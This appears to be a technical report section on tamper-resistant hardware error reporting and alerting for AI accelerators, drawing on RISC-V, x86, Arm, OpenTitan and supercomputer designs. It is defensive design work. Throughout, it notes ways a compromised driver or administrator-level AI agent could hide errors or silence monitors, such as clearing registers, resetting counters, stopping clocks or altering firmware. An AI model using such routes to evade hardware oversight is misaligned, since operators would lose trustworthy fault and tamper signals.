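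The switch exists mainly to prevent false error reports at start-up. When memory first receives power, its contents are arbitrary and the check bits do not match the data, so every first read could look like an error. Arm, whose processor designs have a similar switch, recommends that hardware with this problem start with the switch off, so that start-up software can prepare the hardware before turning reporting on. Arm's *Reliability, Availability, and Serviceability (RAS)* likewise describes the control as a way to disable reporting while software initialises.

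That is a reason to keep recording off briefly after power-on, but not to let software turn it off a month later.

### Which settings a chip can fix

A chip can fix most of RERI's settings permanently and still conform. Software may write any value to nearly every field, but the hardware only has to return a legal value on a later read. If a chip has "else", the field that enables recording, wired to 1, a program that writes 0 gets no error message, but the field still reads 1 and recording continues. RISC-V notes that the smallest conforming record needs only two bits of storage, the valid bit and the read-in-progress bit, and that the rest may be constant. Such a chip would have "else" wired to 1, since a record that could never log anything would be pointless.

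| Setting | Possible fixed value | Cost of fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording switch ("else") | 1 | The hardware must prepare its memory before the first read, and nobody can switch off a faulty detector |
| Signal for critical errors | High priority | The monitor must be ready to receive signals as soon as the chip starts |
| Signal for deferred errors | Low or high priority | The monitor receives alerts about data that nothing may ever use |
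| Signal for corrected errors | Low priority | A worn memory cell can produce a stream of alerts that nobody can stop |
| Counting of corrected errors | 0 or 1 | At 0, every corrected error sends a signal and there is no running total; at 1, a signal comes only when the counter overflows |
| Timer for injecting test records | 0 | Engineers need another way to test the monitor's response |

Sending a signal only when the error counter overflows is meant to reduce noise, but it can also hide errors. RERI's counter works this way, and Arm's normally does too. Arm allows 8-bit counters, which overflow at the 256th error when started from zero, and 16-bit counters, which overflow at the 65,536th. Software that can reset the counter can postpone the signal indefinitely.

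Excluding the injection timer, these settings take up eight bits, so each record has 256 possible configurations. Fixing every setting except the signal for corrected errors leaves four. Because records work independently, someone verifying the design can examine them one at a time, and four configurations are few enough to test exhaustively along with the rest of the circuit.

The start-up delay is probably small on an accelerator, because hardware that can write 4 terabytes a second could fill 100 gigabytes of memory with valid data in about 25 milliseconds. Losing the ability to silence a faulty detector is more serious, because chips do ship with faulty detectors. Kleen (2004), in *Machine check handling on Linux*, notes that some error reports are unreliable in hardware, and that Linux assumes the firmware has disabled the broken ones. On a chip with recording permanently on, such a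 detector would keep filling its record for the life of the chip. If the detector has its own record, it does not interfere with the others, and the monitor can ignore its entries. Somebody could still misuse this filter, but it acts after the hardware has made the record, so another reader can see what it removed.

A designer cannot control everything within the standard. The valid bit has to change, so the monitor needs a way to clear it. RERI also leaves the routing of signals beyond the record up to each platform, so a signal wired permanently on can still end at an interrupt that nothing receives.

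A record can also look empty because the bank has no power. RERI permits an unavailable bank to return zeros for every read, and a healthy chip's status registers also read as zeros. The header of a working bank is never all zeros, because its version field reads 1. A monitor that checks the header whenever it checks the records can therefore distinguish a working bank with no recorded errors from an unavailable one.

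### How server processors divide the same job

Server processors had error records long before RERI, and the two main families differ in how much their switches can hide.

Intel and AMD's x86 processors record hardware errors in machine-check banks. According to Kleen, Intel introduced the general design with the Pentium Pro, and each bank covers the errors of one subsystem, such as a cache or the connection to memory. Each bank has a control register with 64 flags, one for each possible error. Clearing an error's flag stops the processor from raising an exception, an urgent interruption that forces the operating system to respond, but the processor still records the error. Intel's *Machine-Check Architecture* states: "Error logging happens regardless of the setting of these bits."

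This is safer than RERI's switch, because masking the exception leaves the evidence in place. But according to Intel, software is responsible for clearing a bank's status register by writing zeros to it, so any program with the operating system's privileges can easily erase the evidence.

Intel's *System Architecture Overview* describes another switch, a control-register bit that turns machine-check exceptions on or off for the whole processor. If an error calls for an exception while the bit is off, Intel specifies that the processor enters a shutdown state. Disabling these exceptions therefore makes a serious error more conspicuous, the opposite of what happens with RERI's "else" bit. However, the machine loses whatever it was doing, and on a cluster where thousands of accelerators work on one training run, a single shutdown might stop all of them.

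Corrected errors are treated less strictly. According to *Machine-Check Architecture*, the interrupt for corrected errors is off by default, so system software has to enable it for each bank. Linux also has two similar-sounding settings for these errors. One stops the system from looking for them but leaves the entries in the banks, where someone else could find them. The other clears the entries without logging them. A designer who has to offer a mask for corrected errors should offer the first kind.

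Entries can also survive a restart on x86. In the start-up procedure in *Machine-Check Architecture*, firmware clears the banks only at power-on, so the old entries can still be logged after a warm reset. The UEFI Forum's *Common Platform Error Record (CPER)*, a standard format for passing on such entries, includes a flag that marks an error as belonging to an earlier session.

Settings that survive a restart can break error reporting by accident. Kobryn (2025), in *x86/mce*, fixed a fault in Linux that appeared when one copy of the system started another without a full reset. The old copy left behind marks showing which processor core was responsible for each bank, so the new copy's cores could not claim the banks and error reporting broke. The fix clears the marks at shutdown. The marks were needed only because recording and signalling depended on software claiming each bank.

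Arm's design makes it easier to tell whether a chip has fixed its settings. Each group of error records has a read-only feature register that shows whether reporting is always on or software can control it, and shows the same for the main interrupts. With RERI, a monitor would have to write 0 to the switch and see whether the 0 took effect, which is awkward on a chip in use.

Arm also defines an optional register that controls which software can access the error records. Arm processors separate software into security states. An ordinary operating system runs in the Non-secure state, trusted services run in the Secure state, and confidential virtual machines run in the Realm state. The register can give each of these three states full, read-only or no access. Read-only access suits an operating system because it can read which memory has failed but cannot erase the record or turn off recording.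 The restriction also covers the settings for interrupts and for injecting test faults.

This protection has two drawbacks. After a reset, all three states have full access to the records until more privileged firmware restricts it. A chip may also omit the register altogether. However, Arm specifies that Secure or Realm software without access to the records can still read a summary of which ones hold errors.

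### Firmware that sees the error first

Servers already have software that sits below the operating system and could guard the records from it. In firmware-first handling, the firmware deals with an error before the operating system learns of it. UEFI Forum's *Firmware First Error Handling*, from the industry group that standardises how firmware and operating systems communicate, sets out the order of events:

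1. At start-up, the firmware arranges for errors of the chosen kind to trigger its own routine.
2. When an error occurs, the routine copies the details into a block of memory and marks the block as valid.
3. The routine clears the error from the hardware.
4. It interrupts the operating system, which reads the block.

The arrangement has practical advantages. Intel (2018) gives the example of a failing memory module. The hardware records an address, but a technician needs to know which module to replace, and the operating system may need to identify the failing row inside it. Translating the address requires details of how the manufacturer wired the board, which the firmware has and the operating system usually lacks. The UEFI Forum adds that firmware can work around known faults in the chip and contain errors before they spread.

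The third step matters most for security because the original entry is gone by the time the operating system is notified of the error. Only the firmware's copy remains, and the operating system has nothing to check it against.

In that sequence, nothing prevents an operating system from reading or clearing the hardware registers before the firmware reads them. *Platform first error handling*, an AMD patent (Liberty, Sridharan and colleagues, 2021), describes a circuit that enforces the order. The firmware sets a "cloaking" register, which the operating system cannot change. The circuit then checks every attempt to access the error registers and allows those from the firmware. If the operating system tries to read a register, the circuit returns zeros, and if it tries to write to one, the circuit ignores the write and may notify the firmware. Error interrupts meant for the operating system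 go to the firmware, which decides whether to pass them on. The firmware can also turn cloaking off briefly, for instance to let the operating system stop using a damaged page of memory.

The arrangement needs no cooperation from the operating system and can be invisible to it. The patent covers graphics processors as well as ordinary ones, and allows the firmware to run on a separate small processor, so the idea would also apply to an accelerator. The patent does not show that AMD has built the circuit into a product.

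This is strong protection against a compromised driver or an AI agent with administrator rights, since neither could erase an entry or mask an interrupt. But the circuit gives the firmware the power that it takes from the operating system. Liberty and colleagues write that returning zeros gives the operating system "a false impression of the current error state", and their design allows the firmware to maintain that impression permanently. If an intruder has altered the firmware, the operator sees a machine with no errors, because the circuit prevents the operating system from reading the real error state.

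The value of the exchange depends on how well the firmware resists alteration. Firmware changes less often than a driver, and manufacturers can require a signature before the chip accepts a new version. But it also has to process errors, and each routine that does so gives attackers a possible way in. Intel's *MCHammer* (2025) responded to a researcher's report that a flaw in error handling allowed entry to a privileged firmware mode. It stated that a protection dating from 2009 or earlier kept Intel's own platforms safe.

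A designer can keep most of the benefit without giving the firmware sole control. One version of the AMD design lets the operating system read the registers but not write to them. Intel's status registers have a bit that shows whether firmware may have edited an entry. The bit warns of altered firmware only if the circuit sets it automatically, because an intruder who controlled the bit would leave it at zero. An even better design would send each new entry to two readers, such as the firmware and a separate monitor, before either can clear it, so that an intruder would have to control both to hide an error.

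### One memory error under two designs

An accelerator might be running a language model when two bits flip in one word of the memory that holds the model's weights. The error-correcting code cannot repair two flipped bits in a word, and the model's program soon tries to read that word.

Both versions of this accelerator have one RERI record for the memory controller and another for the arithmetic unit. In the adjustable version, the driver can write to both records, and the memory controller's recording switch is at 0 (off). A start-up script may have failed to turn it on, or someone may have turned it off. In the fixed version, the switch is wired to 1, and the signals for deferred and critical errors are permanently on. The driver can read the bank of records, but only the monitor can write to it.

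| Step | Adjustable version, recording off | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| The memory controller reads the damaged word | It may or may not detect the damage | It detects the damage and marks the data as poisoned |
| Recording | The valid bit stays at 0 | The record shows a deferred error in memory data, with its address and time |
| Signalling | No signal | A signal goes to the monitor |
| The arithmetic unit receives the word | It may calculate with a wrong weight | It refuses the poisoned data and records a critical error |
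| The driver tries to clear the record | There is nothing to clear | The attempt has no effect |
| Someone inspects the chip a week later | The record looks like that of a healthy chip | The monitor has a copy of both entries |

The outcome for the adjustable version depends on whether the memory controller keeps poisoning bad data when recording is off, which RISC-V recommends but does not require. If it does, the arithmetic unit still catches and records the error, provided its own switch is on. The operator then learns that something used corrupt data, but not where the corruption began. If poisoning stops along with recording, the calculation uses the wrong weight. Most random flips in a large model change its answers very little, so users are unlikely to notice, and the damaged word stays in use until something overwrites it.

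A warm reset does not help. If the bank keeps its contents, the switch stays at 0. If the bank loses them, the switch returns to the starting value the designer chose, which may also be 0.

In the fixed version, the monitor copies the entries, checks that no new error arrived while it was reading, and clears the records. The driver takes the address from the monitor's copy and stops using the page of memory that contains it. If the monitor has crashed, the entries stay in the bank through a warm reset. A power cut would destroy them, so the chip would have to copy serious entries into non-volatile memory to preserve them.

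The fixed version causes more trouble than the adjustable one when the detector itself is faulty. Suppose a manufacturing flaw makes the memory controller falsely report a deferred error every few seconds. With the adjustable version, the owner can switch off reporting for that unit until a repair is available. With the fixed version, the owner has to set the monitor to discard the false reports, and if the flaw also marks good data as poisoned, programs will keep stopping until someone replaces the card.

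A reasonable compromise is to lock both recording and the signal for critical errors on, and leave the signal for corrected errors adjustable. Corrected errors cause most of the noise, and the monitor can still collect their entries at its next regular check if their signal is masked. The choice is less clear for deferred errors. Their signal could also be adjustable if the arithmetic unit reliably rejects poisoned data, because any attempt to use the data would then produce a critical error, whose signal nobody can mask.

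## Sending alerts over circuits that detect interference

A signal that nobody can mask still has to reach the monitor. If someone cuts the wire that carries it, the monitor receives nothing, just as it does when the chip is healthy.

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a small security chip that stores a computer's keys and checks its firmware. Its monitor is a central circuit called the alert handler, which receives security events from circuits all over the chip, sorts them, and starts a response. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the alert handler describes the wiring in detail. The project also publishes its source code, so readers can check the description against the circuit.

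### Paired wires and a four-step handshake

Each alert line connects a sender, next to the circuit that detects the event, to a receiver in the alert handler. The line has three pairs of wires. One pair carries alerts to the receiver, and the other two carry acknowledgements and test requests back to the sender.

The two wires in a pair must carry opposite values. If both carry 0 or both carry 1, something has interfered with them, and the alert handler raises a separate alert. A disturbance in the power supply could cause this by pulling both wires low, as could a probe that forces one wire to change. The receiver has to accept matching values that last a single clock cycle, though, because one wire may harmlessly change a cycle later than the other.

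Sending an alert takes four steps:

1. The sender reverses the values on the alert pair.
2. The receiver reverses the acknowledgement pair.
3. The sender returns the alert pair to its resting values.
4. The receiver returns the acknowledgement pair to its resting values.

The sender then pauses for two cycles, and repeats the steps for as long as the event continues.

The handshake lets the two ends run on different clocks. Suppose a sender running at 100 MHz signalled an alert for one cycle, or 10 nanoseconds. A receiver running at 24 MHz reads its inputs every 42 nanoseconds, so it would miss about three in four of these alerts. With the handshake, the sender holds the alert until the receiver acknowledges it.

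If the sender has to wait for an acknowledgement, interference with the acknowledgement wires could hold up alerts. OpenTitan's receiver therefore passes on an alert as soon as the alert pair first changes, without waiting for the handshake to finish, so the first alert gets through even if later ones are held up. The sender also checks the wire pairs coming from the receiver. If one is invalid, the sender puts the same value on both alert wires, which the receiver treats as interference. The documentation describes the alert wires as switching between 0 and 1 together, but the code printed in OpenTitan's *Module Definition* sets both to 0.

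Paired wires can't reveal every fault. If a wire breaks and settles at its resting value, the pair stays valid until the sender next tries to use that wire. If something holds both wires at their resting values, the pair stays valid indefinitely, which looks the same as having no alerts to send.

### Test pings

The alert handler sends test requests, called pings, to check that a silent line still works. It sends a ping by reversing the signals on the ping pair, and the alert sender has to answer with the full four-step handshake. If no answer arrives within a time limit, the alert handler raises an alert. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* gives a default limit of 256 cycles. An answer without a request also raises an alert.

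If a real alert leaves the sender just before a ping arrives, the receiver takes the alert as the answer to the ping. The answer to the ping follows a few cycles later, and the receiver takes that as the alert. The mix-up delays the alert by about one handshake but does not lose it.

The pings come at random times, because anyone who could predict them could restore a line just before each one. The alert handler chooses the times with a pseudo-random generator and adds fresh random bits to it about every 500,000 cycles.

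A successful ping shows that the wires and the sender work. It does not test the detector behind the sender, because the sender responds without involving the detector. A memory controller with its error detection switched off would still pass every ping, so engineers need another way to test detectors, such as injecting artificial errors.

### How often each line gets a test

OpenTitan's documentation states that the alert handler pings the senders "periodically every few microseconds". The source code gives a much longer interval.

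OpenTitan's *Line Coverage for Module* shows the code of the ping timer. The timer draws a random 16-bit number, sets one bit to 1 so that the wait is at least four cycles, and counts down to zero, which takes about 32,770 cycles on average. It then pings an alert line, waits again, pings an escalation line (which carries orders to respond), and repeats. The timer therefore pings an alert line about every 65,540 cycles.

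The code chooses the alert line at random each time, and may choose the same one twice in a row. With 64 lines, the average time between tests of any one line is

64 × 2 × 32,770 ≈ 4.19 million cycles.

OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip runs its processor at 100 MHz and its peripheral circuits at 24 MHz. The average interval between pings of the same alert line is 42 milliseconds at 100 MHz and 175 milliseconds at 24 MHz. Because the lines are selected at random, some go much longer than average without a ping. There is a 1 per cent chance that none of the next 292 pings will test a given dead line. That many pings take about 0.19 seconds at 100 MHz.

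"Every few microseconds" is therefore wrong as a typical interval, even between pings of any kind, which come about 0.33 milliseconds apart on average at 100 MHz. The clock would have to run at roughly 10 GHz for the average to be 3 microseconds. Fewer than 1 per cent of waits are shorter than 5 microseconds. The same documentation page gives 500,000 cycles as about 16 pings, or one every 31,000 cycles, which agrees with the code. A designer who relied on the phrase would expect to detect a dead line about 10,000 times sooner than the circuit does on average.

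The code also tests some lines less often than others. The documentation's list of parameters gives 64 alert lines, but *Hardware Interfaces* lists registers for 65. With 65 lines, the timer draws a number from 0 to 127 and subtracts 65 if the number is 65 or higher. Each of the first 63 lines can then be picked by two numbers, but each of the last two by only one, so the last two are tested half as often, on average once every 84 milliseconds at 100 MHz. If the timer draws a line that is switched off, it skips the test, so switching off some lines doesn't make tests of the others more frequent.

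Forty-two milliseconds is fast enough to alert an operator, who will take seconds or minutes to react, but too slow to stop a single short action by the model. In that time, an accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could generate about 300 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model.

### From an alert to a response

Start-up firmware sorts the alerts into four classes. An alert in any class raises an interrupt, and software on the chip's processor is supposed to deal with the cause and then clear the interrupt. Escalation is for cases where the software fails to do so, and it can start in two ways.

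Escalation can start when alerts accumulate. In OpenTitan's worked example, the 16th alert in a class triggers it, on the assumption that the processor "is wedged or taken over". If several alerts in a class arrive in the same cycle, they count as one, because OpenTitan expects alerts to be rare.

The other trigger for escalation is an interrupt that software does not clear in time. A timer starts when the alert raises the interrupt, and OpenTitan's example allows 10,000 cycles, or 0.1 milliseconds at 100 MHz. The timer is off by default.

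The timer works well against a crashed processor but is much weaker against an intruder, because a compromised program can clear every interrupt promptly without addressing the cause. If the program can also reset the count of alerts, it can prevent both kinds of escalation. OpenTitan lets firmware block such resets, so alerts accumulate whatever the software does.

An escalation has up to four phases, each with its own length and response. The lengths below come from OpenTitan's example. OpenTitan also suggests the responses, but each chip's designer decides which to use.

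| Phase | Length in cycles | Start at 100 MHz | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Immediately | Send the processor an interrupt that it cannot mask |
| 1 | 10,000 | After 10 microseconds | Reduce the software's privileges |
| 2 | 100,000 | After 110 microseconds | Erase secret keys |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | After 1.11 milliseconds | Reset the chip |

The phases add up to 1,111,000 cycles (about 11 milliseconds at 100 MHz or 46 milliseconds at 24 MHz), but the most severe response begins after 111,000 cycles. Other schedules are much shorter. A test program in OpenTitan's *Software APIs* goes from an unmaskable interrupt to disabling the chip and then to a reset in phases of 1,000, 1,000 and 300 cycles.

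For the most urgent alerts, a designer can start the final response in phase 0, on the first alert. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* gives a minimum delay of 4 cycles from the alert to the response, or 40 nanoseconds at 100 MHz, if every circuit involved shares a clock. If the sender has a separate clock of the same frequency, delivering the alert takes at least 6 to 8 cycles.

The escalation lines also use paired wires, with one pair in each direction. A pulse of one cycle is a ping, and a longer pulse is an order to respond. While the order lasts, the receiver switches its return wires back and forth to confirm it. If the incoming pair becomes invalid, the receiver carries out the response immediately, because it may not be able to report the problem. Interfering with an escalation line therefore triggers the response that an attacker might have wanted to prevent. However, an accidental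 fault in the same wires can also reset a healthy chip.

### The crash snapshot

A severe response can hide what caused it. Disabling part of the chip may set off a burst of new alerts, and an investigator who looks afterwards cannot tell which alert came first.

The alert handler continuously outputs a copy of its state, which shows the alerts that have occurred, the count and timer for each class, and the phase each class has reached. With 64 alert lines, the copy is about 275 bits. When an escalation reaches a phase chosen in advance, the copy freezes until software clears every class that has escalated. If the firmware has blocked clearing, the copy stays frozen until a reset.

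OpenTitan recommends freezing the copy at the start of the first phase whose response has many side effects, and storing it in a part of the chip that always has power. Debugging hardware can read the copy without using the chip's main internal connection, which may have stopped working.

The snapshot identifies the alert lines involved but contains no memory address, date or time. Those details belong in an error record. An accelerator that used both would need to save the error records at the same moment as the snapshot, before the response could overwrite them.

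### If the alert handler goes quiet

An alert handler that has stopped working can't send pings or report its own failure, so each receiver on the escalation lines counts the cycles since it last received a ping. If the count gets too high, the receiver carries out its response by itself and continues it until the next reset.

This works only if there is a known maximum to the gap between pings. Random selection has no maximum, because an unlucky line can always miss another turn. The alert handler therefore pings its four escalation lines in a fixed order, and only the waiting times are random. Each line normally receives a ping about every 262,000 cycles, or 2.6 milliseconds at 100 MHz. The code sets the guaranteed maximum by allowing two of the longest possible waits and two of the longest possible time limits for each of the four lines:

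4 × (2 + 2) × 2¹⁶ = 1,048,576 cycles.

Teros Technology's *Entity*, a summary of the receiver's code, describes a further safety margin of four times this maximum. A receiver therefore responds after about 4.19 million cycles without a ping, or 42 milliseconds at 100 MHz.

Software can turn the ping timer on but not off. The receivers begin counting only when the first ping arrives, so they can't detect whether the start-up firmware has failed to turn the timer on. After the first ping, only a reset or a stopped clock can end the pings without triggering the response.

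The alert handler also checks itself for faults. It keeps duplicates of its important counters. The codes for the ping timer's valid states differ from one another in at least five of nine bits, so a disturbance that flips one or two bits produces an invalid state. If the ping timer enters an invalid state or its duplicate counters don't match, it raises its ping alerts permanently. The same kind of fault in an escalation timer triggers every response.

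### Alerts depend on clocks and resets

Chips save power by stopping the clocks of idle blocks (sections of the chip that each do a particular job), and sometimes reset one block while the others keep working. A sender in a stopped block can't answer a ping. To avoid false alarms, OpenTitan's clock and reset managers signal to the alert handler which blocks are stopped or in reset. The receivers for those blocks then acknowledge pings themselves and ignore alerts.

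Anyone who can stop or reset a block can therefore silence its alerts without touching the alert settings. The *Programmer's Guide* acknowledges this and gives the example of cryptographic blocks with clocks that software can stop.

Stopping a block's clock is often harmless, because the block then does no work and has little to report. But a reset erases any alert that the sender has stored but not yet delivered. The risk is more serious when a detector monitors something outside its own block, such as the temperature of a neighbouring circuit, because that circuit can keep running unmonitored after the detector's clock stops.

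Every protected detector and its sender should run on a clock and reset that the monitored computation cannot control. Where that is impossible, the designer should assume that anyone who controls the clock or reset can mask the alert.

OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the clock manager gives software different amounts of control over different groups of circuits:

| Circuits | Software's control over the clock while the chip is awake |
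|---|---|
| Alert handler, sensors and timers | None |
| Cryptographic blocks | Can request a stop, which takes effect only when the block is idle |
| Peripherals such as USB | Can stop the clock directly |

The arrangement for cryptographic blocks is a good compromise for an accelerator's compute units because it saves power without letting software stop alerts from a block that is still working. However, software can request low-power mode, which overrides these restrictions for all circuits except those that manage power, clocks and resets. A safety monitor on an accelerator would have to keep running in every power mode in which any part of the chip can still compute.

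A stopped clock in the alert handler itself is harder to handle. The escalation receivers share that clock, so their counters stop too, and the missing pings trigger no response. OpenTitan's clock manager can compare the main clocks with a separate, slower clock that is always on. It detects a stopped clock within two to four cycles of the slow clock, or 10 to 20 microseconds at 200 kHz, and OpenTitan provides an alert for such errors. But the alert handler can't process that alert if its own clock has stopped. For attacks on the clock, the *Programmer's Guide* recommends a separate network that needs no clock and connects the most critical detectors directly to the most severe response.

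### Extending the design to an accelerator

OpenTitan's design allows at most 248 alert lines, whereas a large accelerator has thousands of compute units. If 10,000 units each had a line to one alert handler, the lines would need 60,000 wires, and bringing all of them to one place would be much harder than testing each line often enough. The timing is fairly easy to fix. With the same ping timer running at 1 GHz, the average interval between tests of a line would be about 0.66 seconds, but each ping takes only a few cycles, so the waits between pings could be shortened a hundredfold, reducing the interval to about 7 milliseconds.

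A more practical layout would divide the units into groups of 100, each with a small collector that passes alerts on to the main alert handler. Each collector needs its own ping timer. If it only merged its 100 lines into one, the main alert handler could not identify which unit sent an alert, and its pings would test only the last part of the route. Working in parallel, the 100 collectors would again test each unit about every 7 milliseconds on average at 1 GHz, without shortening the waits. A faulty or compromised collector could block alerts from 100 units, so it should have as few adjustable settings as possible. All the collectors can be copies of one circuit, so engineers would need to verify the design only once.

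OpenTitan's way of counting alerts also scales badly. If 1,000 units failed in the same cycle, its counter would rise by only one. Rare false alerts would add up too. If each of 10,000 units produced one a year, the chip would have about 27 a day, and a counter that nobody reset would reach 16 in around 14 hours.

Power saving needs more care on an accelerator than on a security chip. Accelerators stop and restart their compute units as the work changes, so OpenTitan's exception for stopped blocks might apply to hundreds of units at any moment. The driver or the control processor's firmware often decides which units to stop, and either may be part of the monitored computation. The sender in each unit could run on a clock that never stops, so that it answers pings even while the rest of the unit is stopped. The alert handler would then need no exception for stopped units, though each unit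 would use a little more power.

Many accelerators consist of several dies, which are separate pieces of silicon in one package. OpenTitan's escalation lines need the same clock and reset at both ends, which is difficult to arrange between dies. The four-step handshake works across different clocks, but each alert line would need six connections between the dies. A better design would give each die its own alert handler, which can respond locally and exchange a few signals with the others. Darjeeling, a version of OpenTitan for building into larger chips, can serve individual dies and has a module that receives alerts from the surrounding chip, though parts of Darjeeling are still in development. The alert handlers could also ping one another regularly, so that if one failed, its neighbours would respond.

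If the dies exchange alerts as messages on a shared data link, paired wires no longer protect the content, because anyone who can write to the link can send a well-formed message. The sender would need to add a cryptographic code that an intruder can't compute, and a counter that lets the receiver detect missing or repeated messages.

How much of OpenTitan's wiring an accelerator needs depends on who might interfere with it. A compromised driver or an AI agent with administrator rights has no direct access to wires inside a chip, so most of the protection against them comes from sending alerts by a route that doesn't involve software and keeping clocks, resets and alert settings out of their control. Single wires with frequent pings might be enough in that case. Paired wires are more useful against an owner with physical access, who could disturb the chip's power supply or tamper with the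 connections between dies.

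## Giving the monitor its own network, as supercomputers do

An alert that has left the accelerator still has to get out of the server, and it normally does so through the host. Supercomputer designers built another route more than twenty years ago because they were worried about faults rather than sabotage. A machine with tens of thousands of processors usually has a few broken ones, and a crashed processor cannot report its own failure. So the designers added separate wiring, and separate computers that could start, inspect and stop every processor without relying on its software.

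### Blue Gene/L

IBM designed Blue Gene/L for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with delivery planned for 2005. Its 65,536 compute nodes each had their own processor chip, memory and small operating-system kernel. The machine had more than 250,000 parts to start, control and monitor, including sensors, fans and power supplies (Gara, 2005).

This work fell to the service node, an ordinary computer (or group of computers) outside the main machine. Almási, Bellofatto and colleagues, in *An Overview of the Blue Gene/L System Software Organization*, describe how its commands reached a compute node:

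1. The service node sent a command over a private Ethernet network that carried nothing else.
2. A small programmable chip, or FPGA, on the circuit board received it. Each board held 32 compute nodes, so the whole machine needed about 2,200 of these chips.
3. The FPGA translated the command into JTAG, a standard serial interface for testing chips, which passes bits in and out one at a time.
4. The JTAG circuit inside the compute chip read or wrote a register or a small on-chip memory, or suspended or reset the processor cores.

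The service node did not rely on any software on the compute node, so it could start a node that had none. It wrote a short loading program into the node's memory through JTAG, and that program then received the kernel the same way. The kernel took up about 64 kilobytes, enough for about 16,000 PowerPC instructions. GCOS III, which Anderson judged too large to verify, had at least 200,000 instructions. The compute nodes had no disks, so an altered kernel would not have survived a restart.

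The same link let engineers read performance counters without disturbing the program, and examine a node after it had crashed. *Blue Gene/L compute chip* (Bellofatto, Douskey and colleagues, 2005) calls this access "nonintrusive". Almási and colleagues had already decided to hide the control path from applications "for security and reliability reasons" before delivery, when they had tested their software only on simulators.

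The service node measured fan speeds and supply voltages itself, but for many other events it relied on reports from software on the nodes. Some of these reports could also travel over the JTAG link, through a "mailbox" in the chip's memory where the node left them for the service node to collect. Although these reports travelled out-of-band, their accuracy still depended on the node's software.

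The service node could read a register directly, without the node's help, but if software on the node had already cleared that register, the reading wouldn't show the error. Error records therefore still need protection even when the monitor has its own network.

### Blue Gene/Q and its catalogue of events

Blue Gene/Q, two generations later, kept this arrangement and added standard responses to events. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *BlueGene/Q RAS Events* (2014) lists each event's identification number, the software component that detects and reports it, its severity and, in many cases, an automatic action. The severities are INFO, WARN and FATAL, and FATAL means the program will presumably fail.

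| Reported by | Event | Severity | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel on the compute node | Unexpected operation in the kernel | FATAL | End the job, free its nodes, mark the node as having a software error |
| Firmware on the node | Uncorrected error in the level-2 cache | FATAL | End the job, free its nodes, mark the node as faulty |
| Firmware on the node | Summary of corrected memory errors | INFO | None |
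| Machine controller, outside the node | Board powered off after overheating | FATAL | End the job, free its nodes, mark the board as faulty |
| Control system, outside the node | Program on an input/output node misses a heartbeat | FATAL | End the job, free its nodes, mark the node as having a software error |
| Control system, outside the node | User denied administrative authority | INFO | None |

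The control system carries out these actions, and a node can't block them. Marking a node as faulty changes an entry in the service node's database, and Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *RAS_EVENT* explains that no group of nodes containing a faulty compute node can then start. The mark for a software error is much weaker because it disappears when the control system frees the nodes, which the same event usually triggers. Clearing the mark makes sense after an accidental crash, since the next job gets a fresh kernel, but after an attack it would put the node back into service before anyone had examined it.

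The component column shows which reports depend on the node. Firmware running on the node reports most memory and cache errors, but temperature readings bypass it. According to IBM Redbooks (2013), a circuit in each compute chip sends its temperature straight to the FPGA on the board. The machine controller also has its own event for a serious hardware error in a compute chip, which is separate from the firmware's event and also ends the job. The controller's event would be valuable against a hostile node if software on the node cannot mask the signal that triggers it.

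Bursts of events are another weak point. The node's firmware compresses a burst of similar events into one message with a count, and the control system issues a warning when its queue of event messages is full. A node that sent enough false events might crowd out reports from its neighbours. If each node had its own small queue, it could crowd out only its own reports.

The last row of the table shows that the designers trusted the people with access to the machine. The machine ended a job over a missed heartbeat but only logged an attempt by someone to use privileges they did not have. The catalogue also has messages for failed attempts to disable the alarms from a board's power converters, so the control software evidently had a command to mask those alarms. Changing the machine controller's logging levels at least produces an INFO message that records the change.

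All these events went into a central log. Argonne National Laboratory's log-analysis tool, *LogAider*, processed 60 million messages that the Blue Gene/Q machine Mira had logged over five years, or about 33,000 a day. Some of the messages marked fatal came from administrators' maintenance checks. To find tampering in such a log, the operator of an AI cluster would need a trustworthy list of planned maintenance to compare it with.

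### Cray XC

Cray's XC machines used ordinary Intel processors and, in some nodes, NVIDIA GPUs, so they resemble AI servers more closely than Blue Gene does. Each blade (a board holding several nodes) and each cabinet had its own controller. These controllers reported to a management workstation over a separate Ethernet network. Cray called this setup the Hardware Supervisory System.

The most detailed hardware errors reached that network through the Linux kernel on the node. Schutkoske explains in *Cray XC System Node Level Diagnosability* that the kernel read processor, memory and PCIe errors (PCIe is the link between the host and devices such as GPUs) and sent them to the blade controller, which forwarded them to the workstation. A compromised kernel could have left out any error, and the supervisory system would have passed on the rest.

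The controllers collected temperatures, voltages and power readings out-of-band. They also used a separate bus to read each GPU's total memory errors, as long as the node and the GPU had power. These totals did not depend on the driver, though they may have depended on firmware inside the GPU. Schutkoske's *Cray XC System Diagnosability Roadmap* lists a history of machine-check errors among the data available out-of-band for Intel's Haswell processors. An investigator could compare that history with the kernel's reports, and would have reason to suspect the kernel if an error appeared only in the history.

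Cray also built a JTAG debugger into the machine so engineers could inspect a processor without attaching equipment. Unlike Blue Gene's counter readings, these inspections briefly paused the processor, and a program that tracked time carefully might have detected the pause.

Administrators could choose how long the supervisory system's database kept sensor readings, and anyone who could shorten that period could delete evidence. A program on each controller checked for memory errors and overload, and logged a warning when memory use passed 75 per cent. Because the program ran on the controller it monitored, an intruder who took over the controller could have disabled the program too. A check run from the workstation or a neighbouring controller would be harder to defeat.

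### IBM Power servers

IBM's Power servers rely more on firmware. According to IBM's documentation for POWER7 servers, firmware handles each machine check, identifies the failing device and logs the error. The operating system receives a result in which the error is already classified. In the OpenPOWER Foundation's specification, for example, "WARNING" means that the error destroyed no data and needs no response from the operating system.

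Like firmware-first handling on other servers, this makes it harder for a hostile operating system to suppress a report. How much harder depends on where the firmware runs. Firmware on the service processor has its own processor and memory, while firmware on the main processors shares them with the software it reports on.

### Which reports would survive a hostile node

Suppose an attacker controls all the software on a node's main processors, including its firmware, but nothing on the service network. The outcomes below follow from the published designs, not from tests with hostile software.

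| Machine | Report | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/L | Fan speeds and supply voltages | Yes |
| Blue Gene/L | Events sent by software on the node | No |
| Blue Gene/Q | Chip temperature | Yes |
| Blue Gene/Q | Memory and cache errors reported by firmware | No |
| Blue Gene/Q | Hardware errors detected by the machine controller | Yes, if the node cannot mask the signal |
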